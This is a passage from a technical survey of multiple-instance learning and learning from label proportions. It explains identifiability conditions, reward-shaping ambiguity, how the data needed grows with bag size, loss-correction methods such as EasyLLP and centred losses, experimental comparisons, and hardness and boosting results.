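Under the any-positive rule, bag labels cannot show whether an instance is positive if it always appears alongside another instance that is. Suppose the bags are photographs, the instances are patches of each photograph, and the label is positive when the photograph shows a boat. If every photograph with a harbour wall also has a boat in it, the learner cannot tell whether the wall patches are positive. Changing their label would not change the maximum in any photograph, because the boat already makes it 1. More photographs of the same kind would not help, but a single photograph of a harbour wall with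 no boat would be labelled negative, which would show that the wall patches are negative.

Doran and Ray turned this into a condition in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*. They treated each bag as a distribution over instances and required every negative instance to have a nonzero probability of appearing in some negative bag. They showed that a learner can then learn to label instances accurately. With unlimited data, every negative instance eventually appears in a negative bag and, by definition, no positive instance does, so the negatives are exactly the instances seen in negative bags. Without further restrictions on the labels, the condition is also necessary, because the learner could label as positive any negative instance that never appears in a negative bag and still match every bag label, as with the harbour wall.

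Doran and Ray's assumption, which they call mild, is stronger for some data than for others. For written solutions, with "wrong" as the positive label, it requires every sound step to appear sometimes in a correct solution. If a model never solves a certain problem, all its solutions to that problem are positive bags, so they don't show that any of the steps are sound.

The simple rule of clearing whatever appears in a negative bag also needs each instance to have a definite label. Where the same features can be positive in one case and negative in another, the learner needs a stronger assumption. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, assume that negatives look the same on average in positive and negative bags, and that the learner knows π₀, the share of all instances that are negative. The expected loss on single instances is then

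E[ℓ₊] + π₀·E_neg[ℓ₋ − ℓ₊],

where E averages over all instances and E_neg over those in negative bags. The first term treats every instance as positive. The second uses the negative bags, whose members are all certainly negative, to replace the wrong loss on negatives with the right one. This is again a correction for contamination, with the negative bags as a pure source. When bags are random draws of k instances, the learner can even work out π₀, because a bag is negative with probability π₀ᵏ. If 51.2% of bags of three are negative, for example, π₀ is 0.8.

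### Episode returns

The argument for random bags relies on replacing one member of a bag while leaving the others unchanged. An episode's return is also a sum, but its steps cannot always be replaced this way, because each step begins in the state where the previous one ended. Replacing a step with one that leads to a different state changes which steps can follow.

This leaves a large family of step rewards that the returns cannot tell apart. Let r_t be the reward for the step from state s_t to state s_{t+1}, and choose any function φ that assigns a number to each state. Define new rewards by

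r′_t = r_t + φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t).

Adding these up over an episode of H steps, every φ in the middle appears once with a plus sign, for the step that enters the state, and once with a minus sign, for the step that leaves it. What remains is

r′_0 + … + r′_{H−1} = r_0 + … + r_{H−1} + φ(s_H) − φ(s_0).

If φ is zero at the start and end of an episode, the episode's return stays the same. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell called φ a potential function and proved that adding it in this way never changes which policies are best.

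An example episode has the steps A, C and D, with true rewards of 3, 0 and −1. It passes through two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂. The table gives the true rewards and two alternatives.

| Potential | A | C | D | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true rewards) | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| φ(s₁) = −3, φ(s₂) = −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| φ(s₁) = −4, φ(s₂) = 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |

The second row assigns the whole return to the last step. In the third row, the best step scores as low as the worst, and the step that contributed nothing scores highest. Anyone who used these scores to find the weak step would be misled, however many returns they collected.

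The best policy stays the same because the total reward still to come changes by the same amount for every way of continuing from a given state. After step A, the true rewards still to come add up to −1, while those in the second row add up to 2, which is 3 more. Any other continuation from s₁ would also gain 3, so the order of the continuations doesn't change. An agent that looks ahead to the end of the episode therefore makes the same choices under all three sets of rewards, but one that takes the step with the highest immediate reward may not.

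If every episode starts in the same state and the data combine every route into a state with every continuation from it, the returns determine the step rewards up to a potential function φ. This follows from an argument by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. If two sets of step rewards give the same returns, the differences between them must add up to the same amount on every route into a given state. That amount depends only on the state, so it serves as φ.

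Further assumptions about the rewards can reduce this freedom. If A had to earn the same reward in every state, a single episode of A, A, A with a return of 9 would fix that reward at 3. Few such assumptions hold for written solutions. The state is all the text so far, so φ can take a different value for every unfinished solution, and the same sentence may be sound in one argument and a mistake in another.

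## What larger groups cost when the label is a proportion

Proportions from random bags determine every instance's probability of being positive if there is unlimited data. When data is limited, how much more of it larger bags require depends on whether it is measured in bags (m) or instances (n), and papers differ in which they use. Doubling the bag size halves the number of labels that a fixed set of instances yields, so a method that needs no more bags than before still needs twice as many instances.

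### Predicting proportions is cheap

*On Learning from Label Proportions* gives a bound for the easier task of predicting the proportions of new bags. The learner picks a yes-or-no rule from a class with *VC dimension* d, the largest number of instances that rules in the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error on the proportions of new bags exceeds its error on the training bags by at most ε, provided that

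m ≥ (64/ε²) · (2d ln(12k/ε) + ln(4/δ)).

The bound depends on bag size k only through a logarithm. With ε = 0.1, increasing k from 10 to 1,000 raises that logarithm from 7.1 to 11.7, which raises the bound by at most 65%. The bags must be independent draws, but the members of a bag may depend on one another in any way.

The bound does not apply to individual instances, because false positives and false negatives in the same bag cancel. Suppose a rule mislabels 10% of all instances, with both kinds of error equally common. In a random bag of 10, one kind typically outnumbers the other by about one, so the predicted proportion is off by about 10 percentage points. In a random bag of 1,000, the surplus is about ten, so the prediction is off by only about one point, even though the rule still mislabels 10% of instances.

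The same paper also bounds instance error in terms of bag error when bags are close to random. If a rule predicts nearly all proportions to within ε, the share of instances it mislabels is at most of the order of ε²k, where k is the bag size. Keeping that share at some level e requires ε² to be about e/k, which turns the factor 64/ε² in the earlier bound into 64k/e. With this bound, the number of bags needed grows slightly faster than the bag size, and the number of instances slightly faster than its square.

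### Correcting borrowed labels

*Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more direct method called EasyLLP. It estimates the loss on single instances from bag labels, then trains with that estimate as if the instance labels were known.

Imagine that each instance borrows the label of a randomly chosen member of its own bag. With probability 1/k it gets its own label. Otherwise it gets the label of an unrelated instance, which is positive with probability p, the share of positives in the whole population. The average loss under borrowed labels is therefore a mixture:

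(1/k) × true loss + ((k − 1)/k) × loss under random labels.

The learner can calculate the second part without instance labels, because it depends only on the features and on p, and the average of the bag proportions is a good estimate of p. Subtracting that part and multiplying the remainder by k gives, on average, the true loss. This works for any loss function and any model.

There is no need to draw the borrowed labels at random. EasyLLP replaces each draw with its average, which gives every member of a bag the loss

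(k(α − p) + p) · ℓ₁ + (k(p − α) + 1 − p) · ℓ₀,

where α is the bag's proportion, ℓ₁ is the loss if the instance is positive and ℓ₀ the loss if it is negative. Take bags of 10 from a population that is 30% positive. In a bag with three positives, the weights on ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are 0.3 and 0.7. In a bag with four they are 1.3 and −0.3, and in a bag with two they are −0.7 and 1.7. The weights always add up to 1, but a single extra positive moves them by a whole unit.

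These swings explain why the estimate gets noisier as bags grow. The proportion in a random bag typically differs from p by √(p(1 − p)/k), and the formula multiplies this difference by k, so the weights typically swing by √(kp(1 − p)). With p = 0.3, that is about 1.4 in bags of 10 and about 14 in bags of 1,000. Averaging over the members of a bag does not remove the noise, because they all share the same α. The variance of the estimate therefore grows in proportion to k. With randomly drawn labels and no averaging, it would grow with k². The variance also depends on p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller when 1% of instances are positive than when half are, so the method suits rare events such as purchases after a click.

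### Centring the bag loss

For squared loss, we can stop the noise from growing. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − h(xᵢ) be a predictor's error on instance i, where h(xᵢ) is the predicted probability, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the errors over the whole population. The squared loss on single instances is the average of eᵢ², which equals σ² + μ².

The learner cannot see any eᵢ, but it can see their average in each bag, ē, which is the bag's proportion minus the average prediction for its members. It can also estimate μ, by subtracting the average prediction over all instances from the average of all the proportions. In 2025, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used these two quantities to define a loss for each bag:

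k(ē − μ)² + μ².

If k independent errors each have mean μ and variance σ², their average ē has variance σ²/k, so (ē − μ)² is σ²/k on average. Multiplying by k and adding μ² gives an expected bag loss of σ² + μ², which equals the expected squared loss on an instance.

For example, suppose 30% of a population is positive and a predictor's average prediction is 0.35, so μ = −0.05. In a bag of 10 with four positives and an average prediction of 0.37, ē is 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03. The centred error is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08, and the bag's loss is 10 × 0.0064 + 0.0025 = 0.0665. One bag's loss is a poor estimate of the predictor's true squared loss, but the average over many bags approaches it.

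Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, had already corrected the squared bag error differently, with the loss kē² − (k − 1)μ². Its average is also σ² + μ², but its noise differs. If μ is not zero, kē² contains the term 2kμ(ē − μ), which averages zero but has variance 4kμ²σ². Subtracting μ before squaring removes this term. The two losses are the same when a predictor's overall rate is correct.

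A very unusual bag can have a loss close to k, and a few such bags could mislead the learner. For their proofs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore drop the centred term for any bag whose count is off by more than about √k times a slowly growing factor. In their preliminary experiments, the method worked well without this step.

### How many instances the learner needs

The guarantees depend on whether the problem is *realizable*, meaning that the true probabilities belong to the class of predictors the learner searches. The table shows how the required number of instances changes with bag size k and target regret β. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the predictor class, so the figures for k = 10 and β = 0.01 are useful only for comparison.

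| Method | Conditions | Instances | k = 10, β = 0.01 | Number of bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyLLP (2023) | Any bounded loss | k²/β² | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Realizable, no noise in labels | k³/β | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Centred loss (2025) | Squared loss | k/β² | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Centred loss (2025) | Squared loss, realizable | k/β | 1,000 | 100 |

When every instance has a label, learning usually takes 1/β² = 10,000 labels in general and 1/β = 100 in the realizable case. The centred loss needs the same numbers of bags, so one bag label is worth about one instance label, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the bag size k. Using bags therefore loses little if you pay for each label and unlabelled instances are free, but it loses a great deal if the set of instances is fixed. For example, a million clicks in bags of 1,000 are worth about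 1,000 labelled clicks.

The two rows for the centred loss are the ends of a range. If γ is the average squared difference between the best predictor in the class and the truth, the number of instances needed grows as k(γ + β)/β². When γ is no larger than the target regret β, the class needs at most about twice as many instances as one that contains the truth.

The number of bags needed does not depend on bag size, as an example shows. Suppose half of all instances have a certain feature, and the learner has to find out whether 55% of those with the feature and 45% of the others are positive, or the reverse. Half the population is positive in both cases, so the overall rate can't distinguish the two hypotheses. In a random bag of 100, 55 members might have the feature by chance. The first hypothesis then predicts 50.5 positives and the second 49.5, a gap of 1, while the count varies by about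 5 through chance. In a bag of 10,000, 5,050 members might have the feature. The predictions are then 5,005 and 4,995, a gap of 10, and the count varies by about 50. For a single labelled instance, the gap is 0.1 and the variation 0.5. The gap is always a fifth of the variation, so each label gives equally strong evidence.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues used this family of examples to prove that every method needs at least about k/β instances in the hardest realizable cases. The theorem applies only to bags larger than about 1/β, so it does not cover bags of 10 when β is 0.01, although the guarantee for the centred loss does.

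Bag labels are more informative when the candidates differ in their overall rates. If one candidate predicts that 55% of the population is positive and the other predicts 45%, about 100 instances give the same evidence whether each has its own label or all 100 share a single proportion. When the overall rates differ by Δ, about 1/Δ² instances are enough to choose between two candidates, whatever the bag size. Li and colleagues show the same for choosing between "always positive" and "always negative", where m proportions from bags of k instances are as useful as mk labels. For yes-or-no prediction with noisy labels, they constructed classes of rules for which the number of instances must grow at least as fast as √k, which leaves a gap between the known lower bound and growth in proportion to k.

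The k³ in the table also overstates how hard the noise-free case is. Li and colleagues call that dependence on bag size loose. They proved that when some rule in the class is perfect, a learner that picks whichever rule matches the most bag counts exactly needs a number of bags that grows only with log k. If a rule is wrong about an odd number of a bag's members, its count for that bag must be wrong, so a rule that mislabels just 1% of instances gets the count wrong in at least 43% of random bags of 100.

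This method fails when labels are noisy. Suppose that all instances are identical, 51% of them are positive, and the learner must choose between "always positive" and "always negative". A bag can match either rule exactly only if all its members have the same label, which happens in about one in 500,000 bags of 20. The 2025 guarantees allow noisy labels even in the realizable case.

### Tests with bags of up to 512

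Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the centred loss on four datasets: handwritten digits (even or odd), small photographs (animal or machine), particle-physics data and census records. They shuffled each dataset, split it into bags, with sizes doubling from 1 to 512, and trained neural networks on the proportions. They compared the centred loss with EasyLLP, Li and colleagues' loss and two versions of proportion matching, which fits a bag's average prediction to its label. They repeated each test ten times with new bags and starting weights.

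The centred loss gave the highest accuracy on single instances at every bag size and length of training. The other methods did reasonably well on small bags but fell far behind on large ones, and the gap was widest when training was short. For each method, the researchers tried eight learning rates and reported results for the one with the best test accuracy. This treats the methods equally, but it uses labelled test instances, which someone with only bag labels would not have.

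They also measured the noise directly. They drew a feature x uniformly between 0 and 1, made each instance positive with probability x², and estimated the squared loss of a predictor that outputs x, which is truly 1/6. With about a million instances, the variance of the centred estimate stayed near 0.034 as bags grew from 2 to 128, and reached 0.055 at 256. The variance of the other two estimates grew in proportion to bag size. In this example μ is −1/6 and σ² is 5/36, so the extra term in Li and colleagues' loss has a variance of about 0.015k, or almost 4 in bags of 256.

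The small rise at a bag size of 256 came from the way the program estimated the average prediction. For each bag, it used the rest of a batch of 1,024 instances, which at that size is only three other bags. Centring therefore needs a good estimate of the population average, which more unlabelled instances would provide.

### Losses other than squared error

Advertisers often train with *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. A confident mistake can make this loss arbitrarily large. In September 2025, Applebaum and colleagues extended centring to log loss and many other loss functions.

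They started from the fact that any loss on a yes-or-no label has the form ℓ₀ + yD, where D = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ is the extra loss if the instance turns out to be positive. The learner can average ℓ₀ over all instances without labels. The average of yD is p times the average of D, plus the covariance between y and D, which measures how far the two vary together. Only the covariance requires labels, and the learner can estimate it from each bag as

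(α − p) × (sum of D over the bag − k × population average of D).

Multiplying this out gives a sum over all pairs of members, with the label taken from one member and the value of D from the other. Terms that pair different members average to zero because the members are independent, so only the terms that pair a member with itself remain, and these give the covariance.

In a random bag, the first factor is typically of size 1/√k and the second of size √k, so their product does not grow with bag size. EasyLLP uses the same expression without subtracting the population average, so its second factor can be of size k, which is why its variance grows. Applebaum and colleagues proved that the variance of their estimate is at most 2.5 times the average of D², for bags of any size.

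Because log loss can be very large, a plain average over bags may depend too much on a few of them. The learner therefore compares candidate predictors in a tournament. For each pair, it splits the bags into groups, averages the difference in loss within each group and takes the median of those averages. The regret is about √(k/n) in general and k/n in realizable problems, the same dependence on bag size as for squared loss. If bags differ in size, their average size replaces k.

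The method also handles more than two classes, such as the number of items a customer buys. If the report gives the number of customers who bought none, one, two and so on, the guarantees often do not depend on the number of classes, c. If it gives only the total number of items bought, the regret grows with c².

### When a low-variance estimate fails

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues compared many of these methods on image datasets with 10 or 100 classes and bags of 16 to 128 images. Their method, moment matching, trains on pairs, triples and larger sets of bag members. The table shows test accuracy on ten classes of photographs, averaged over four bag sizes. The last column is for bags made by grouping similar images.

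| Training method | Random bags | Bags of similar images |
|---|---|---|
| EasyLLP | 29.4% | 10.9% |
| Applebaum and colleagues | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Proportion matching | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| Moment matching | 84.2% | 87.7% |

Moment matching had the best average in all nine combinations of dataset and grouping. The poor results for EasyLLP and for Applebaum and colleagues' loss on random bags are more surprising, since their guarantees require random bags. Ma and colleagues attribute these results to negative losses. In the earlier example, a bag with four positives put a weight of −0.3 on ℓ₀. With log loss, ℓ₀ can grow without limit as the network becomes more certain that the members are positive, which can push the estimated loss far below zero. On bags of similar images, both methods ended up predicting a single class for all images.

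The guarantees limit the noise in the estimated loss of each fixed predictor, and the sample sizes they require depend on how many predictors the learner can choose from. A large network that passes over the same bags many times can find predictors whose estimated loss is far too low. The 2023 EasyLLP paper reported a milder form of this problem, in which test accuracy slipped as training went on, and predicted that larger datasets would reduce it. The centred squared loss cannot fall below zero because it is a sum of two squares, but Ma and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

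Even with moment matching, the best method, accuracy on random bags fell from 94.0% with bags of 16 to 66.7% with bags of 128. The 50,000 training images make 3,125 bags of 16 but only about 390 of 128, so a large drop is to be expected if accuracy depends mainly on the number of labels.

A test on blood cells used more realistic groups, with most bags made up of cells from one patient. Macro-F1, which gives rare and common cell types equal weight, rose from 51.8% to 69.8% when Ma and colleagues increased the maximum set size from three cells to eight. The best competing method scored 58.4%. Ma and colleagues chose the version of each model with the highest test score, so all these figures are biased somewhat upward.

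Larger sets also take more computing. With 100 classes, there are 176,851 possible combinations of labels for sets of up to three members and about 4.6 million for sets of up to four, which Ma and colleagues found too computationally demanding.

### The cost of computation

Even when there are enough bags to single out a good predictor, a computer may not be able to find it in reasonable time. A *linear threshold* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and labels the instance positive if the total exceeds a cut-off. When every instance has a label and some linear threshold fits them all, standard algorithms find one quickly. According to Li and colleagues, Saket showed in 2021 and 2022 that the same task is NP-hard with label proportions, even when a perfect rule exists. This means no algorithm solves every case efficiently unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

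Although the problem is hard in the worst case, efficient methods are possible when bags are random and the learner minimises squared loss. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give such a method for linear predictors, which output the weighted total of the features directly. The average prediction for a bag is then the prediction for its average member, so the learner needs only each bag's average features and its label. The centred loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so small downhill steps lead to the bottom. Their algorithm takes one step per bag and skips any bag whose average features are unusually far from the population's. It needs about 1/β² bags, or about 1/β if the best linear predictor has almost no loss.

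*Boosting* is another way to avoid a hard search. It combines many weak predictors, each slightly better than chance, into a strong one. In ordinary learning, the algorithm trains a weak predictor, gives more weight to the examples that predictor got wrong, and repeats. If a weak predictor exists for every weighting of the examples, some weighted vote of weak predictors is right on every example.

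Makhija and Saket (2024), in *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels*, proved that this fails for label proportions, even with bags of two. Suppose items X, Y and Z form three bags, XY, YZ and XZ, and each bag is labelled as having exactly one positive member. Any labelling of the items satisfies at most two of the bags. However the bags are weighted, the learner can satisfy the two heaviest, which carry at least two-thirds of the total weight. A weak predictor therefore exists for every weighting, but no vote can satisfy all three bags, because no labelling does.

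Makhija and Saket's construction does the same for any accuracy of at least 50% and below 100%. It places instances on a high-dimensional sphere and puts two in a bag when they are far enough apart. For every weighting of the bags, some linear threshold reaches the chosen accuracy, but no rule of any kind does noticeably better on the original bags. As with X, Y and Z, no fixed labelling of the instances satisfies all the bags, so the theorem does not rule out boosting when some rule fits every bag. A similar construction covers the any-positive rule, for weak predictors that satisfy less than two-thirds of the bags.

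They also found a way to get a strong predictor from a weak one without boosting. The learner merges many small bags into larger ones, adds up their counts and looks for a rule that gives the exact count for a modest share of the merged bags. If a rule gets 5% of the small bags wrong, a merged bag made of hundreds of small ones will contain many errors, and they will seldom cancel exactly. A rule that matches even a tenth of the merged bags must therefore be right about nearly all the small ones.

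If a weak learner matches a fraction a of the merged bags, merging on the order of 1/(εa²) small bags gives accuracy 1 − ε on the small bags. With ε = 0.05 and a = 0.1, that is 2,000 small bags, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can find the weak rule, which may itself be hard.

In their experiments, much smaller merged bags were enough. They used artificial data labelled by a linear rule and merged up to 50 random bags of 15 instances at a time. A linear model trained on 15,000 merged bags gave the exact count for only 11% of the merged bags and 67% of the small ones, but it labelled 96% of single test instances correctly. When they made the bags difficult by building them from pairs of nearly identical instances with different labels and pairs of nearly opposite instances with the same label, the three figures fell to 6%, 41% and 92%.

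## What larger groups cost when one positive member decides the label

A proportion changes whenever a member of a bag turns from negative to positive, but under the any-positive rule only the first positive member changes the label. The label on a large bag can therefore give almost no information about its members. Even so, the number of bags a learner needs under this rule to label new bags grows only with the logarithm of bag size, though learning to label single instances can require far more.

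### Probably approximately correct learning

Most results on the any-positive rule use *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct", a framework Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives m random examples, labelled by an unknown rule from a known class, and must return a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples. Since a random sample can be unrepresentative, the learner may fail with probability at most δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of training samples must lead to a rule that is right on at least 95% of new examples. The guarantee must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples.

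A class is efficiently learnable if the number of examples and the computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. *On Learning from Ambiguous Information* (Auer, 1998) applies this definition to MIL by treating each whole bag as one example, so ε is the share of new bags that the rule mislabels.

### Rectangles and independent members

Dietterich and colleagues' upper and lower limits on a molecule's shape define a box in d dimensions, which theorists call an axis-parallel rectangle. In *PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples*, Long and Tan (1998) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning such boxes from bags. They assumed that the instances in a bag are drawn independently from one distribution and that the features of each instance are independent of one another. Ignoring logarithmic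 factors, their bound on the running time is d⁵k¹²/ε²⁰, where k is the bag size and ε is the permitted error. Doubling k multiplies the bound by 4,096, and halving ε multiplies it by about a million.

In *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (2000, first presented in 1997), Auer, Long and Srinivasan dropped the assumption about features and greatly improved the bounds. They still needed independent instances. They proved that if bags can come from any distribution, an algorithm can learn rectangles in time polynomial in both d and k only if RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists believe.

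The difficulty comes from a connection to *DNF formulas*, which are lists of conditions joined by "and" within each group and by "or" between groups, such as "spam if it has a link and an unknown sender, or an attachment and no subject line". To express such a formula with bags, each message becomes a bag of k copies, one for each group of conditions. Every copy has k blocks of features. Copy j has the message's features and their opposites in block j, and zeros in all the other blocks. A rectangle whose ranges all start at zero always allows zeros, so its upper limits in block j affect only copy j. An upper limit of zero on "no link" in block j then allows copy j only if the message has a link. The bag is positive when at least one copy meets all the conditions in its block, which is exactly when the message satisfies the formula.

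An algorithm that learned rectangles from every kind of bag would therefore also learn DNF formulas. The members of these bags are copies of one message, which independent draws would almost never produce.

The conclusion about RP = NP applies to learners that must return a rectangle. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, noted that nobody had settled the case where the learner may return any kind of rule. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, have since shown that DNF formulas are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption, which is that certain very simple functions can stretch short random strings into longer ones that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random. Their result holds even if the number of groups of conditions grows very slowly with the number of features.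 The number of groups is the bag size in the encoding above, so the bags do not have to be large for learning to be hard under this assumption.

Linear thresholds have a similar problem. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) proved that finding one that fits a given set of labelled bags is NP-complete.

### From labelled bags to noisy instances

When the members of a bag are independent, a simple procedure turns MIL into ordinary learning with some wrong labels. Blum and Kalai, in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, described it in 1998:

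1. Pick one instance at random from each bag and discard the others.
2. Give that instance the label of its bag.
3. Pass the results to a learner that can tolerate wrong labels on negative instances.

A positive instance makes its bag positive, so it always gets the right label. A negative instance gets the wrong label when at least one of the other k − 1 members is positive. If a share p of all instances is positive, the probability of this is

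1 − (1 − p)^(k−1).

With bags of five and a positive rate of 10%, the chance that a negative instance shares its bag with a positive one, and so is labelled positive, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. If one instance is drawn from each of a thousand bags, about 100 will be positive, all labelled correctly, and about 900 will be negative, of which about 310 will be wrongly labelled positive. About 310 of the 410 positive labels are therefore wrong, while all 590 or so negative labels are correct.

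This is enough to recover the true rule if data is unlimited, because every negative instance eventually gets a negative label and no positive instance ever does.

The reduction needs instances within a bag to be independent only for the noise rate formula. Positive instances get the right label without this assumption, and instances picked from separate bags are independent as long as the bags are. But every negative instance has the same 34.4% chance of a wrong label only if the other instances in its bag do not depend on what it is. If harbour walls appear only in photographs with boats, for example, wall patches always get the wrong label.

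Written solutions also break the assumption of a single noise rate. Suppose "wrong" is the positive label, as in the work of Jia, Fang and colleagues, and a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. If every solution to a problem starts with the same correct step, that step is labeled "wrong" 90% of the time in the hard problem and 10% of the time in the easy one. A learner that assumes a single noise rate could take this difference as a sign that the hard problem's first step is faulty.

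In *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, Doran and Ray (2016) showed that an ordinary learner can rank positive instances above negative ones even when the noise rate varies between negative instances, as long as each negative instance sometimes appears in a negative bag. According to them, no one else had published a positive result on learning instance labels since Blum and Kalai.

The reduction covers every class of rules that is learnable when random noise affects both labels, and some others, such as parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Noise on both labels makes parity very hard to learn, because the equation from any example may be false. When noise is one-sided, so that only positive labels can be wrong, each negatively labelled example gives a true equation, and enough of these equations determine which bits matter. Diochnos and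 colleagues add that every class known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels is also known to be learnable with random one-sided noise, although no one has proved that this holds for every efficiently learnable class.

### When negative bags become rare

Blum and Kalai also gave a method for rectangles that needs roughly d²k/ε² bags, about 1/k as many as Auer, Long and Srinivasan's method. Auer combined the two approaches into a fast algorithm that compares negative bags with the whole population.

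The algorithm first estimates the share of negative instances from the share of negative bags, as in Peng and Zhang's method. Suppose 90% of instances are negative, and the first feature is above 7 in 12% of all instances and 10% of those in negative bags. Positive instances above 7 then make up 0.12 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 3% of the population, so the rectangle extends beyond 7. If the feature is above 9 in 4.5% of all instances and 5% of those in negative bags, the same subtraction gives zero, so the rectangle must end by 9. Both the estimated share and the use of negative bags to represent all negative instances require the instances to be independent.

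Negative bags become exponentially rarer as bags grow. In the table, 10% of instances are positive. The last column gives the number of bags needed to supply about 1,000 instances known to be negative, if the learner keeps every member of each negative bag.

| Bag size | Negative instances given a positive label | Bags that are negative | Bags for 1,000 certain negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4% | 59% | 340 |
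| 10 | 61.3% | 35% | 290 |
| 20 | 86.5% | 12% | 410 |
| 50 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 3,900 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.003% | 376,000 |

Bags of 10 need slightly fewer labels than bags of 5, because one negative label shows that all 10 instances are negative. Beyond about 20 instances per bag, the number of labels needed rises steeply.

Auer's bound on the number of bags is nevertheless polynomial in bag size, because the algorithm returns the rule that every instance is positive when negative bags are rarer than about the permitted error. In bags of 50 at a 10% positive rate, that rule labels 99.5% of bags correctly, which meets a target of ε = 0.01, but it labels only 10% of instances correctly. Blum and Kalai's reduction does learn the instance rule, but it is practical only while negative bags remain fairly common. They remain common if positives are rare enough. For example, when bags have one positive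 member on average, about 37% of them are negative, however large they are.

### Counting the ways to label bags

Sabato and Tishby dropped the assumption of independence and asked, for any class of instance rules, how many bags a learner needs in order to label new bags. This number grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension for bags.

Suppose the instance rules have VC dimension d, and consider m bags of k instances. If two rules label some bag differently, they must disagree about at least one instance in it. The rules therefore cannot produce more labellings of the m bags than of the mk instances inside them. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, they can label mk instances in at most (emk/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. The VC dimension for bags can reach m only if the rules label some m bags in all 2^m possible ways, which requires

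2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d, or m ≤ d log₂(emk/d).

The bag size k appears only inside the logarithm. For d = 10, the inequality allows at most 77 bags of 10 instances and 153 bags of 1,000, so making bags a hundred times larger only roughly doubles the limit. Sabato and Tishby simplify the inequality to show that the VC dimension for bags is at most 2d log₂(2ek) or 16, whichever is larger. The argument works for any known rule that turns yes-or-no instance labels into a yes-or-no bag label, because it uses only the fact that identical instance labels give identical bag labels. For numerical bag scores, including maxima and averages, they prove bounds that grow with a power of the logarithm of the bag size.

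The logarithm cannot be removed in general. Sabato and Tishby's construction for d = 1 and bags of eight uses three bags, whose 24 instances are all different, and eight rules. Each rule has its own position from 1 to 8 and its own subset of the three bags. It labels the instance at that position positive in those bags and every other instance negative. The rules cover all eight subsets, so together they label the three bags in every possible way, and the VC dimension for bags is 3, the base-2 logarithm of eight. The VC dimension for instances is 1, because the rules cannot label any two instances in all four ways.

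The same instance rule must also apply to every member of a bag. *Homogeneous Multi-Instance Learning with Arbitrary Dependence*, Sabato and Tishby's earlier 2009 paper, covers the case where each position in the bag has its own rule. The VC dimension is then at least k(d − 2), which is 8,000 for d = 10 and bags of size k = 1,000.

### Using an ordinary learner to label bags

The counting argument shows that enough bags identify a good bag rule, but not how to find one. For the any-positive rule, Sabato and Tishby's algorithm MILearn uses a learner for single instances. It gives every instance the label of its bag, as in Blum and Kalai's reduction, but keeps all k members and weights them. Each member of a positive bag gets 1/k of the bag's weight, and each member of a negative bag gets all of it. The weights differ because one positive prediction labels the whole bag positive, which is right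 for a positive bag and wrong for a negative one.

The ordinary learner then looks for an instance rule with a high score, which is the weight of the members it calls positive in positive bags minus the weight of those it calls positive in negative bags. This score never exceeds the total weight of positive bags labelled correctly minus that of negative bags labelled wrongly. Suppose positive bags carry a share W of the total weight of all bags. If some instance rule fits every bag, it finds at least one positive in each positive bag and none in the negative ones, so its score is at least W/k. The best-scoring rule must therefore label bags with a total weight of at least

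1 − W + W/k

correctly. MILearn compares this rule with the rule that every bag is positive, which is right on a share W, and returns the better of the two. Whatever W is, one of them is right on at least k/(2k − 1) of the weight. For bags of five this is 5/9, or 56%, and for bags of 50 it is 50.5%.

These small advantages over chance are enough for boosting, which can use MILearn to produce the weak predictors. Makhija and Saket's proofs that boosting can fail do not apply here, because Sabato and Tishby assume that some instance rule fits every bag. However, the boosted classifier combines predictions for whole bags, so it does not label instances.

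Boosting such weak predictors takes more data than the counting argument implies. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of bags, the bound for the efficient algorithm grows with k² ln k instead of log k. Increasing the bag size from 5 to 50 multiplies this bound by about 240, but multiplies the bound on VC dimension by only 1.7.

MILearn also needs a more capable ordinary learner than Blum and Kalai's reduction does. When members depend on one another, wrong labels can be concentrated on particular negative instances, so the learner must handle any pattern of one-sided error, not just random noise at a constant rate. Sabato and Tishby know of no such learner for rectangles that is efficient in high dimensions, so their algorithm does not contradict the hardness theorem. They do give an example where the algorithm works, a class of linear rules with a gradual transition between negative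 and positive. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) describes another approach for linear thresholds, which needs neither independent members nor a learner for one-sided noise but requires every instance to lie some distance from the cut-off.

### Rules that are right about bags and wrong about instances

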